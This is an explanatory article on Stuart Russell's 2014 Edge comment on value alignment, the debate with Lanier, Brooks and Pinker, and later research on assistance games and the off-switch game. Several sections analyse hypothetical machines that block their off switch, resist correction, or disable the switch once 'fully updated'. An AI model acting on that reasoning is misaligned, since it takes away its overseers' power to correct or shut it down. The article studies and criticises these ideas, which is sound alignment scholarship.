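# Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014) and how its warning about value alignment has aged

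## What did Russell write, and whom was he answering?

*Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) is a comment of about 650 words by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI) with Peter Norvig. It was part of a debate that the website Edge ran in November 2014 on whether advanced AI endangers humanity. Russell thought it might, because the objective people give a machine, a quantity to make as large as possible, leaves out something they care about. A machine that is very good at its job will sacrifice what was left out to increase that quantity. He used the term "value alignment problem" for the task of making a machine's objective agree with what people value, and he wanted AI researchers to treat it as part of their ordinary work.

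### The debate on Edge

John Brockman, a literary agent to many well-known scientists, ran Edge as an "online science salon", where he put a topic to scientists and writers and published their answers. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had both warned in public that AI could threaten human existence, and the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier thought the whole conversation had gone wrong. He visited Brockman and talked for an hour. Brockman published the talk on 14 November 2014 and invited comments of up to 500 words. In his introduction he also mentioned *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. Brockman listed eighteen respondents, with Russell next to last.

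In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) attacked the story that engineers tell about algorithms, in which computers are becoming a new form of life that will surpass people and take over. He did not object to the algorithms themselves. He had worked on face recognition and thought machine translation benefited the world. He compared the story to a religion, with an end of days and a supreme being to hold in awe, and argued that it does damage even if nobody ever builds such a being. Researchers promise too much, disappoint their backers and bring on an "AI winter", when funding dries up and careers end. Users defer to recommendation engines, although nobody can tell whether an engine is measuring their tastes or shaping them.

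Lanier took the economic harm most seriously. Translation software works by matching new text against an enormous number of human translations, and companies must keep collecting fresh examples because slang and news change daily. The translators do not know their work is used this way and earn nothing from it. Lanier wrote that presenting the result as a freestanding artificial mind leaves those people out of the accounts. He likened them to the builders of pyramids, who believed they were serving a god but were serving an elite.

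Lanier offered a thought experiment about extinction in which somebody designs a cheap 3-D-printed drone that can find and kill a person. He saw little difference between teenagers or terrorists sending out swarms of these drones and an AI system doing it. In both cases, he argued, the danger lies in the "actuator", the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and society has to find a way to stop people doing harm with such devices. He thought that worrying about the algorithm was a way for technologists to avoid that political problem.

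Several of the respondents were also sceptical of the alarm, though for other reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had set out his view in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), three days before Lanier's talk appeared. He argued that nobody need worry about malevolent AI for "the next few hundred years", because a machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people to be evil towards them, and the recent advances let machines classify pictures and fit curves but give them no intentions. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, replied on Edge and reposted his reply on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He held that AI was improving steadily but not exponentially, and that if people dislike what an AI system does they will reprogram it. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, contributed the phrase "miracle of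 understanding" for the kind of insight that makes an impossible thing possible. In 2025 GeekWire reported him as saying that AI still needed at least one miracle, and that he had at various times thought it needed three to five.

### The comment, paragraph by paragraph

Russell opened with the physicist Leo Szilard's memory of 3 March 1939, when Szilard showed that neutrons could split uranium and went home thinking that "the world was headed for grief." Russell then went back to 11 September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. Russell concluded that a new idea can overturn an expert's claim of impossibility within hours, whereas Brooks had suggested it would take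 centuries.

The anecdote is a good one, but it proves less than it seems to. Szilard had his idea within hours of Rutherford's dismissal, but demonstrating it took another five and a half years. A single famous case also doesn't show how often experts are wrong. Russell himself went on to say that none of this proves that the world will be ended by AI, gray goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines) or strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself).

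He then wrote that justifying concern requires only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of catastrophe, not proof. He did not say why the standard should be so low, but presumably it is because even a small chance of losing everything is worth some effort to avoid. Meeting this standard can establish that a risk deserves attention, but not how much attention it deserves.

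Russell also agreed that many arguments for alarm were unconvincing, and he singled out those that rely on Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and those in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious and evil. Brooks and Kelly had attacked these arguments. Russell complained that many contributors had answered only these and ignored the better ones from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

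The better argument starts from what AI researchers mean by a good decision. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. An action can lead to several outcomes, so its expected utility is the average of their numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the machine takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the outcomes, *P* is probability and *U* is the utility function. A machine makes high-quality decisions if it reliably finds actions with high expected utility. It needs neither consciousness nor malice to do this. Somebody has to supply *U*, and Russell assumed the human designer would.

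From this he drew two numbered problems. One is that *U* may not match human values, which are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". The other is that any sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and to gather physical and computing resources, because both help with almost any task. Such aims are usually called instrumental goals, because the system pursues them only for the sake of its assigned task. Both problems bear on Kelly's reassurance. Reprogramming is the remedy for a badly chosen *U*, but a machine maximising that *U* has a reason to prevent the change, since it would no longer maximise that function afterwards.

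The next paragraph contains the comment's most quoted sentence. In it, Russell described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. He wrote that such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

For example, an optimiser might have to divide ten units of water between a farm and a village to maximise the harvest. The two variables are the farm's water and the village's, so *n* is 2, and the harvest depends only on the farm's water, so *k* is 1. If more water always means more crops, the best solution gives the farm ten units and the village none. This happens because the village has no weight in the objective and its water is useful to the farm, not because of any hostility to the village. A less capable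 optimiser might leave the village three units by mistake, so greater skill makes this particular problem worse. The word "often" matters because the optimiser would gain nothing by draining the village's water if the farm and the village drew on separate wells.

Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In these stories, he wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He added that a highly capable decision maker could do irreversible harm, especially if the internet connected it to the world's information, billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. Russell did not name Lanier, but this is the closest he came to answering Lanier's point about actuators. In a connected world the actuators are already in place, and the open question is what will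 control them. Russell did not respond to Lanier's point about the unpaid translators.

Brooks wrote that the Roomba does not know that humans exist and treats a person like any other obstacle. He meant this to show how far machines are from malevolence, and in a vacuum cleaner the ignorance is harmless. But a far more capable machine that also made no distinction between people and other objects would be close to what Russell was worried about.

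Russell then argued that the problem belonged to mainstream AI research. Making better decisions, whatever the utility function, had always been its goal, "not the secret plot of some lone evil genius", and the field was spending billions a year on it. He added that progress was accelerating, commercial investment had outgrown academic research, and senior researchers had become both more hopeful and more worried than a few years earlier.

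Russell wanted the field to change its own goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Taken literally, "provably" implies something like a mathematical guarantee, but Russell did not say what the theorem would be or what it would assume. He expected the problem to turn up early, since even fairly unintelligent machines need some grasp of human values once they work among people. He did not want regulation of basic research. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for it, and that it seemed infeasible and misdirected given the possible benefits.

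Russell ended by comparing AI research to nuclear fusion research. A fusion reactor has to hold a gas far hotter than the centre of the sun, and the reaction stops if the gas escapes its magnetic field. Most fusion research is therefore about containment, and nobody regards it as a safety feature for someone else to add later. Russell wanted AI researchers to treat alignment the same way, and wrote that if they did, "the world need not be headed for grief."

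### What was new

Others had already described the two numbered problems in Russell's essay. Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. That same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long chapter on how a powerful AI system could go wrong without any ill will. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom's book developed both arguments at length.

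Russell had taken up the subject years earlier. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones, and it cited Yudkowsky's chapter. In April 2014 he wrote an opinion article with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning against complacency about superintelligent machines.

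The comment was new mostly in its form and its author. It was a page long, where Bostrom had taken a book, and Russell had co-written the textbook from which a great many AI researchers had learned the subject. He described the danger in terms those researchers use every day, as an optimisation problem with variables missing from the objective, so a reader could follow it without any view on consciousness, the singularity or the date of human-level AI.

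### How people received it

MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* appeared on 18 November, before Russell's comment did. MIRI complained that several contributors had apparently not read Bostrom. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the case for worry rested on Moore's law. MIRI replied that it did not, and that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did, whose median estimate in a survey gave it an even chance by 2050. Kelly could not see what a machine would gain by making itself unalterable, and MIRI gave Bostrom's answer that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. MIRI also objected to Lanier's point about actuators, saying that actuators are not the reason humans rule the planet. It later added a note that Russell had posted "a nice reply" that echoed some of its own points.

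That line also helps date Russell's comment, which went up some days after Lanier's essay of 14 November 2014. Citations of the comment, such as the bibliography entry for *Of myths and moonshine*, give the essay's date instead.

Russell probably lost readers because of the delay. An admirer reposted the full text on a forum where people already followed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work, and another member regretted that the piece had missed the early traffic. Others in the thread were pleased that such an established researcher held a position close to MIRI's. But one reader objected to the word "provably", arguing that "human being" has no mathematical definition and that people's values conflict.

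Outside such circles, Lanier got the attention. Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself* was about his essay. On 30 November, the blog Utopia or Dystopia discussed him at length, alongside the philosopher John Searle and other sceptics, and did not mention Russell. Two articles are weak evidence of how widely a text was read, but they are consistent with the forum member's regret.

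The friendliest notice came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which summarised the comment on 8 December in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). Russell was one of CSER's external advisers, so this was not a detached review, and it went further than he had. CSER wrote that the new approach "would reliably and practically limit the risk of future catastrophe", while Russell had claimed only "cause for optimism". AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, later published the core of the comment as a short statement of the problem on a page titled *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

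The wider argument continued in 2015. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI observed that people were mostly taking sides based on what they associated with the word "AI". Those who thought of films saw mad scientists, while those who spent their days testing image software saw technophobes. Edge's annual question for 2015 was about thinking machines, and Russell used his answer to call for research on value alignment, including ways for a machine to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

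The comment's clearest legacy is the word "alignment". Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". A forum post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the shorter "AI alignment" from the Edge comment to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, to Yudkowsky in 2015 and to the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016; a newsletter and a research forum took the name in 2018. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, however, Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI's drafts roughly support his timing: its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The word may well have reached the field as much through Russell's conversations as through what he published on Edge.

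## Does the argument hold?

Russell's warning rests on four claims: that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies concern, that designers will leave something people value out of a machine's objective, that a capable machine will often push whatever was left out to an extreme, and that it will tend to resist correction. Critics have disputed all four, but the third is precise enough that two computer scientists later proved a version of it.

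### How small a chance is worth worrying about?

Russell's anecdote makes Rutherford look more mistaken than he was. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, defends the "moonshine" remark as perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was talking about reactions triggered by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, which are about as promising a source of power as antimatter made at CERN. Szilard's chain reaction instead used neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they have no electric charge. Rutherford also knew how much energy the atom held and, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

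Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, but Szilard found a different one. That is a good reason to distrust Brooks's "few hundred years", since Brooks was also judging by the methods of his day. But people retell the Rutherford story because his denial failed, so it doesn't show how often such denials fail. Physicists have long denied that anyone can build a perpetual motion machine, and so far they have been right.

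Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had contributed to the Edge debate, objected to the low standard of proof itself. He and Russell argued about it on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker criticized a calculation he had heard from people who worry about extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it then has an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Anyone can use the same reasoning to justify acting against any disaster that is logically possible. Pinker asked whether people should also take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. He thought clever people's time was better spent on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

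Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether it was a good idea. This is a fair answer, but in giving it he raises the standard without saying so, from a bare possibility to a large effort to build the thing and an account of how it could go wrong. The 2014 comment did ask for a "convincing argument" as well as a possibility, and the case for concern depends almost entirely on that argument. Russell told Pinker that he did not find extinction particularly plausible, because people would probably get early warnings and would then either solve the problem or restrict further development.

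### When does a neglected variable go to an extreme?

In the earlier example, the optimiser took the village's water only because the farm could use it. If the farm also needed the villagers to pick the crop, the optimiser would leave them some water, though only as much as the picking required. Russell's claim therefore holds only where the neglected variable competes with the objective for something.

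The amount of harm depends on how people value what they lose. Suppose a machine divides 10 units between x and y and maximises x alone, although people care about both. The table shows what several splits are worth if the true value is √x + √y, and if it is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| x | y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
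| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

If the world starts in the top row, the machine at first raises the true value in both columns by moving to an even split. After that, each further unit of x lowers it. With square roots, the true value falls no lower than 3.16, about 29% below the best. With logarithms, it falls without limit as y approaches zero. Food is a little like the logarithmic case, because half rations leave a person hungry but having no food at all is fatal.

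According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, one premise of the case for expecting extinction is that value is "fragile", so that a machine with values merely similar to human ones would generally create a future worth almost nothing. Russell made the weaker claim that the solution "may be highly undesirable".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), two researchers at Russell's Berkeley centre, worked out when the loss has no limit in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes a world with L attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are finite, so a state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where the function C rises with every attribute. Reducing one attribute therefore frees resources for others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the machine a proxy objective, a stand-in for what people want, that covers only J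 of the attributes, where J < L. The machine then maximises the proxy.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use what that frees up to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state wasn't final. This confirms Russell's sentence about extremes for a world in which all attributes compete, but it doesn't yet establish any harm. If the true value were x + y, giving everything to x would be worth 10, the same as any other split.

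Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For any level of value *u*, however low, maximising any incomplete proxy brings the true value down to *u* or below if two conditions hold. First, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Compactness is also necessary. Without it, there is some level *u* and some incomplete proxy that a machine can maximise while the true value keeps returning to *u*.

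The logarithms in the table meet both conditions if ln x and ln y are the attributes, because ln y has no lowest value. The square roots fail because y cannot fall below zero, and at zero people still have 3.16.

Pinker objected that nobody builds machines with a single goal. Car designers want a car to go fast, but they also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell replied that any number of goals still combine into one ranking of possible futures, and that a list of a thousand goals would still leave some out. For example, nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

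An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how much extra goals help. A content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The example fits the assumptions only if no attribute can fall below zero, because pushing one further below zero would increase its square and leave less room for the others. A proxy that covers one attribute leads to a true value of 10. Covering two gives 14.1, three gives 17.3 and all four give 20. So when the possible loss is limited, Pinker is right that adding goals helps. Under the conditions of Theorem 2 it doesn't help enough, because a proxy that omits a single attribute can still lead to unlimited loss.

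Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two solutions. One is to make the machine leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. That is hard when nobody can list everything outside the proxy. The other is to keep updating the proxy. At x = 2 and y = 8, with square roots, a little more x is worth twice as much to people as a little more y, so they can tell the machine to raise x and then stop it at the even split. With more attributes, they would keep naming the few that matter most at the time.

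This works only if the machine gives up no more y than it must to gain x, it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and people can still change its objective. If it might destroy a lot of y for a tiny gain in x, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

### Would a machine protect itself?

Russell thought a capable machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. For example, a machine might run a village farm's irrigation with the objective of maximizing the harvest. Suppose it estimates that the harvest will be 100 tonnes if it runs all season and 40 if the villagers switch it off halfway, and considers the two equally likely. Its expected harvest is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 tonnes. If blocking the switch reduces the harvest by less than 30 tonnes, the expected harvest is larger with the switch blocked.

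The machine can resist being switched off without fearing death, but it must know about the switch, have some way of blocking it, and have an objective that gives no weight to what the villagers want. A program that sorts photographs doesn't know about the switch and can't block it. Russell covered all of these conditions with "sufficiently capable", which makes the claim sound more general than it is.

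Pinker had complained in his own Edge contribution that stories of AI disaster project "alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal, and that despots and killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate. MIRI agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, but replied that the worry doesn't assume a drive to dominate. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would still do better with more computers and with nobody able to interrupt it.

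Pinker kept making the objection. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was saddened that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental goals. This criticism is not quite fair, because Pinker had discussed the idea with Russell in 2020 and called it fallacious. As counterexamples, he said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony.

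The iPhone makes no plans, so it is not the kind of system Russell had in mind. The bee is a better counterexample. It shows that some goals favour self-sacrifice, so Russell was wrong to write "any" capable system. But the bee also fits his reasoning, which is that a system preserves itself for the sake of its task. It has no reason to do so when its destruction would serve the task better.

### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

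As Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), stories about literal-minded machines refute themselves. They require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker wrote that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context and choosing well between conflicting goals.

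Pinker is probably right that such a machine would understand what people want, but understanding a wish is different from being built to follow it. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature intended and use the loophole anyway, because clients pay for lower bills. Similarly, a machine that maximises the harvest could correctly predict that leaving a village without water would horrify its designers, but the prediction would not change its objective. Pinker's own point about alpha males, that being smart is not the same as wanting something, implies that a machine could understand what people want without having the goal of providing it.

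His objection holds for some machines. If designers can build a system whose objective is to do what the speaker means, better understanding makes it safer. So a lot depends on how the machine gets its objective, and in 2014 Russell assumed that a designer would specify it.

Pinker also trusted testing. He pointed out that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from each failure. Russell replied with the case of Intel's Pentium chip, in which billions of test calculations missed an arithmetic fault. Testing a machine that acts on the world is harder still, because the testers would have to simulate the world. Pinker answered that if the world is too complicated for the testers, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody.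 That is a good reply to stories in which a machine's plans work flawlessly, but it is less reassuring about cruder harms, such as draining a village's well, that take very little foresight.

Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun answered that Facebook had given that up years ago because it was the wrong objective. Russell used the story to rebut LeCun, and it shows that a competent company can make this mistake on a huge scale. But Facebook also noticed the mistake and corrected it, as Pinker would have expected, and the system could not prevent the correction.

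### Do people have a utility function?

All of these arguments assume a "true value" that a machine's objective could match or miss, but some readers of the comment doubted that people have one. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no three numbers can represent those preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. An addict who phones a dealer while wishing not to is also hard to describe with a single function.

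Comparing whole populations raises a further difficulty. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that plausible rules for comparing populations contradict one another. One proof starts, roughly, with a population of very happy people. Making them all slightly happier and adding a large crowd whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse. If the crowd is the right size, evening out everyone's welfare at a level a little above the crowd's is at least as good. Raising everyone slightly is then better. The result is a huge population with lives barely worth living, yet one of the rules holds that the original population was at least as good. The comparisons form a circle, so no function can be consistent with all of them.

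Eckersley concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. Learning the function from people's choices would not solve the problem, because those choices would contain the same circle. He suggested letting the machine treat some comparisons as undecided. It has to leave at least two comparisons in the circle undecided, because if it left only one, the others would imply the answer. Eckersley was less sure what the machine should do when it reaches an undecided comparison. It could do nothing, ask a person or search for a clearly better option, but he thought none of these was ideal.

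This objection weakens Russell's proposed solution more than his diagnosis of the problem. Nobody can prove that a machine's objective matches people's utility function if they don't have one. But in that case, any function a designer gives the machine will misrepresent them somewhere, and they don't need a complete ranking of outcomes to know that the village should have water.

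## What did Russell do next, from the comment to CHAI and Human Compatible?

In 2014 Russell asked for machines whose objective matches what people value. By 2016 he no longer thought designers should try to write that objective down. He proposed instead that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them and asking. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley to develop this idea, and it became the main proposal of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

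### From the talks to the book

Russell told Quanta Magazine that the idea began in Paris in 2014, when he was on sabbatical and taking the metro to a choir rehearsal. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, and it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve "the aggregate quality of human experience". He could not see how a machine would know what improves it. A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he and Bostrom discussed inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell had developed in 1998 for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. He realised that a machine could use it when it was unsure what people wanted. Russell does not mention the Edge comment in this account, so it was probably an early statement of a worry he already had, rather than the origin of his later research.

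By June 2015 he had given a public lecture in Cambridge, hosted by CSER. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) announced it on the Future of Life Institute's website. Russell's slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, reuse much of the comment, including Szilard and Rutherford, King Midas, the neglected variables and the comparison with fusion. A few lines near the end of the long talk already contain the later idea of "cooperative" inverse reinforcement learning. Next to it Russell listed a broad range of guesses about what people want, and a risk-averse agent that therefore explores cautiously.

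In August 2016, Russell and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave Russell over $5.5 million for the center. That same year, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published the two papers that set out the new approach.

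He returned to Edge in February 2017 for an interview, *Defining Intelligence*, and told the Szilard story more carefully than he had in 2014. He said AI could not go from impossible to invented overnight in the same way, because it needs more than one breakthrough. But he thought a gap like the one between Szilard's idea and its demonstration would be too short to work out how to control superintelligent machines.

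*Human Compatible* came out on 8 October 2019. Russell used the name "standard model" for the usual practice of building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people, and proposed three principles to replace it:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

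Russell meant these as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into a machine. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" covers any choice between options. An earlier version appears in *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell's slides for a talk, which MIRI published. There he called the principles "three simple ideas" and wrote "values" instead of "preferences".

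Most reviewers liked the book. The main dissenters, David Leslie in *Nature* and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the *New York Times*, doubted that a machine could be highly intelligent and still lack common sense about what people want. Pinker had made much the same objection. It is weaker when applied to machines built to work out what people want.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explained in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why a robot should not just copy what people seem to want. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee too. An easy fix is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. A harder problem is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if no robot were there. Someone who makes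 coffee quickly and well teaches the robot too little, because it never learns where the spare beans are.

They therefore described value alignment as a game between a person and a robot who share the same reward. The symbol θ stands for what the person wants. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible θ, and updates it as it watches. The best pair of strategies makes this quantity as large as possible:

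E[ Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

Here *R* is the reward at time *t*, *s* is the state of the world, and *h* and *r* are the person's and the robot's actions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and *E* means the average over everything that is uncertain, including θ. Researchers now usually call this setup an assistance game.

In one example in the paper, an office uses paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the true value is, say, 0.52. If the person ignores the robot and makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one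 of each, they are worth 1, which is 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

The game therefore rewards people for teaching and robots for learning, although neither is a goal in itself. The robot also treats instructions as "evidence for what we really want", as Russell told Conn, so a robot serving Midas would have asked whether he wanted his food and his relatives turned to gold too.

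### The off-switch game

A machine that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason. In the game, a robot tries to maximise value for a person but does not know whether its plan is good. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

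Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The machine's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

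Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 6 because that person lets a good plan go ahead and stops a bad one. The machine loses nothing by leaving the off switch working, since the person presses it only when the plan would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

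The advantage of deferring shrinks as people make more mistakes, and disappears at *e* = 0.4, where deferring and acting at once are both worth 2. It also disappears when the machine is certain of the plan's value. If that value is +10, acting and deferring to a perfect judge are both worth 10, and deferring to an imperfect judge is worth less.

These two limits are the same condition. If the plan is good with probability *p*, deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so deferring beats acting only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*. In this example, the machine defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. At *p* = 0.6 most people would be reliable enough, but at *p* = 0.99 the person has to be right more than 99% of the time.

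Sometimes people would want this. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. The paper also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which supports its argument more than a fixed error rate would.

The paper shows that an overconfident machine is hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which plan to propose. The trade-off between being correctable and being useful gets worse as the machine has more actions to choose from.

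### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that keeps learning about people will eventually have little left to learn from them. MIRI calls the resulting problem "fully updated deference". In the example above, suppose the machine could disable its switch, study people until it knew whether the plan was good, and then decide. If the study lowers the payoff by *c*, this is worth 6 − *c*, while deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. If people err one time in ten, the machine does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed this possibility as a limitation of their model.

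This is harmless if the machine has learned what people want, but if it has learned the wrong thing, people can no longer correct it. A blog post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), gives the example of a machine that has concluded that humans want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It asks them what the colour is, and once they answer red, it no longer needs them.

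In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the post, Russell replied that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave every better possibility a probability of zero. *Human Compatible* recommends a prior that gives every logically possible preference some probability, however small. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought that under any learning rule people now know how to write, the machine's average guess at that point would be far from what people value.

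Russell also argued that a small error in the prior would not matter much. If the prior excluded people's true preferences but allowed something that gave them 99.9% of the value, they would still be far better off than through their own efforts. That is true, but he counted the error as small because he assumed it would lose little value. Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, an objective that omits just one attribute can lead to unlimited loss.

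Russell had a better answer to the objection that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for learning them. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that a machine with a faulty rule still would not let anyone repair it. Both points seem sound, so Russell's approach makes the objective easier to get right but offers little protection if the rule for learning it is wrong.

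Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown how small the fault could be. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be, and calculates 2 or 54. Both are larger than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever people tell it about θ. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which loses 50. Even if every other case earns 2, the average result is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

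Asking the faulty machine to shut down doesn't help, because it has no reason to obey. If designers hard-wire the switch, people can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a machine that can bypass the switch will do so. Rewarding the machine for shutting down also fails, because even a machine in perfect working order will then shut itself down. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

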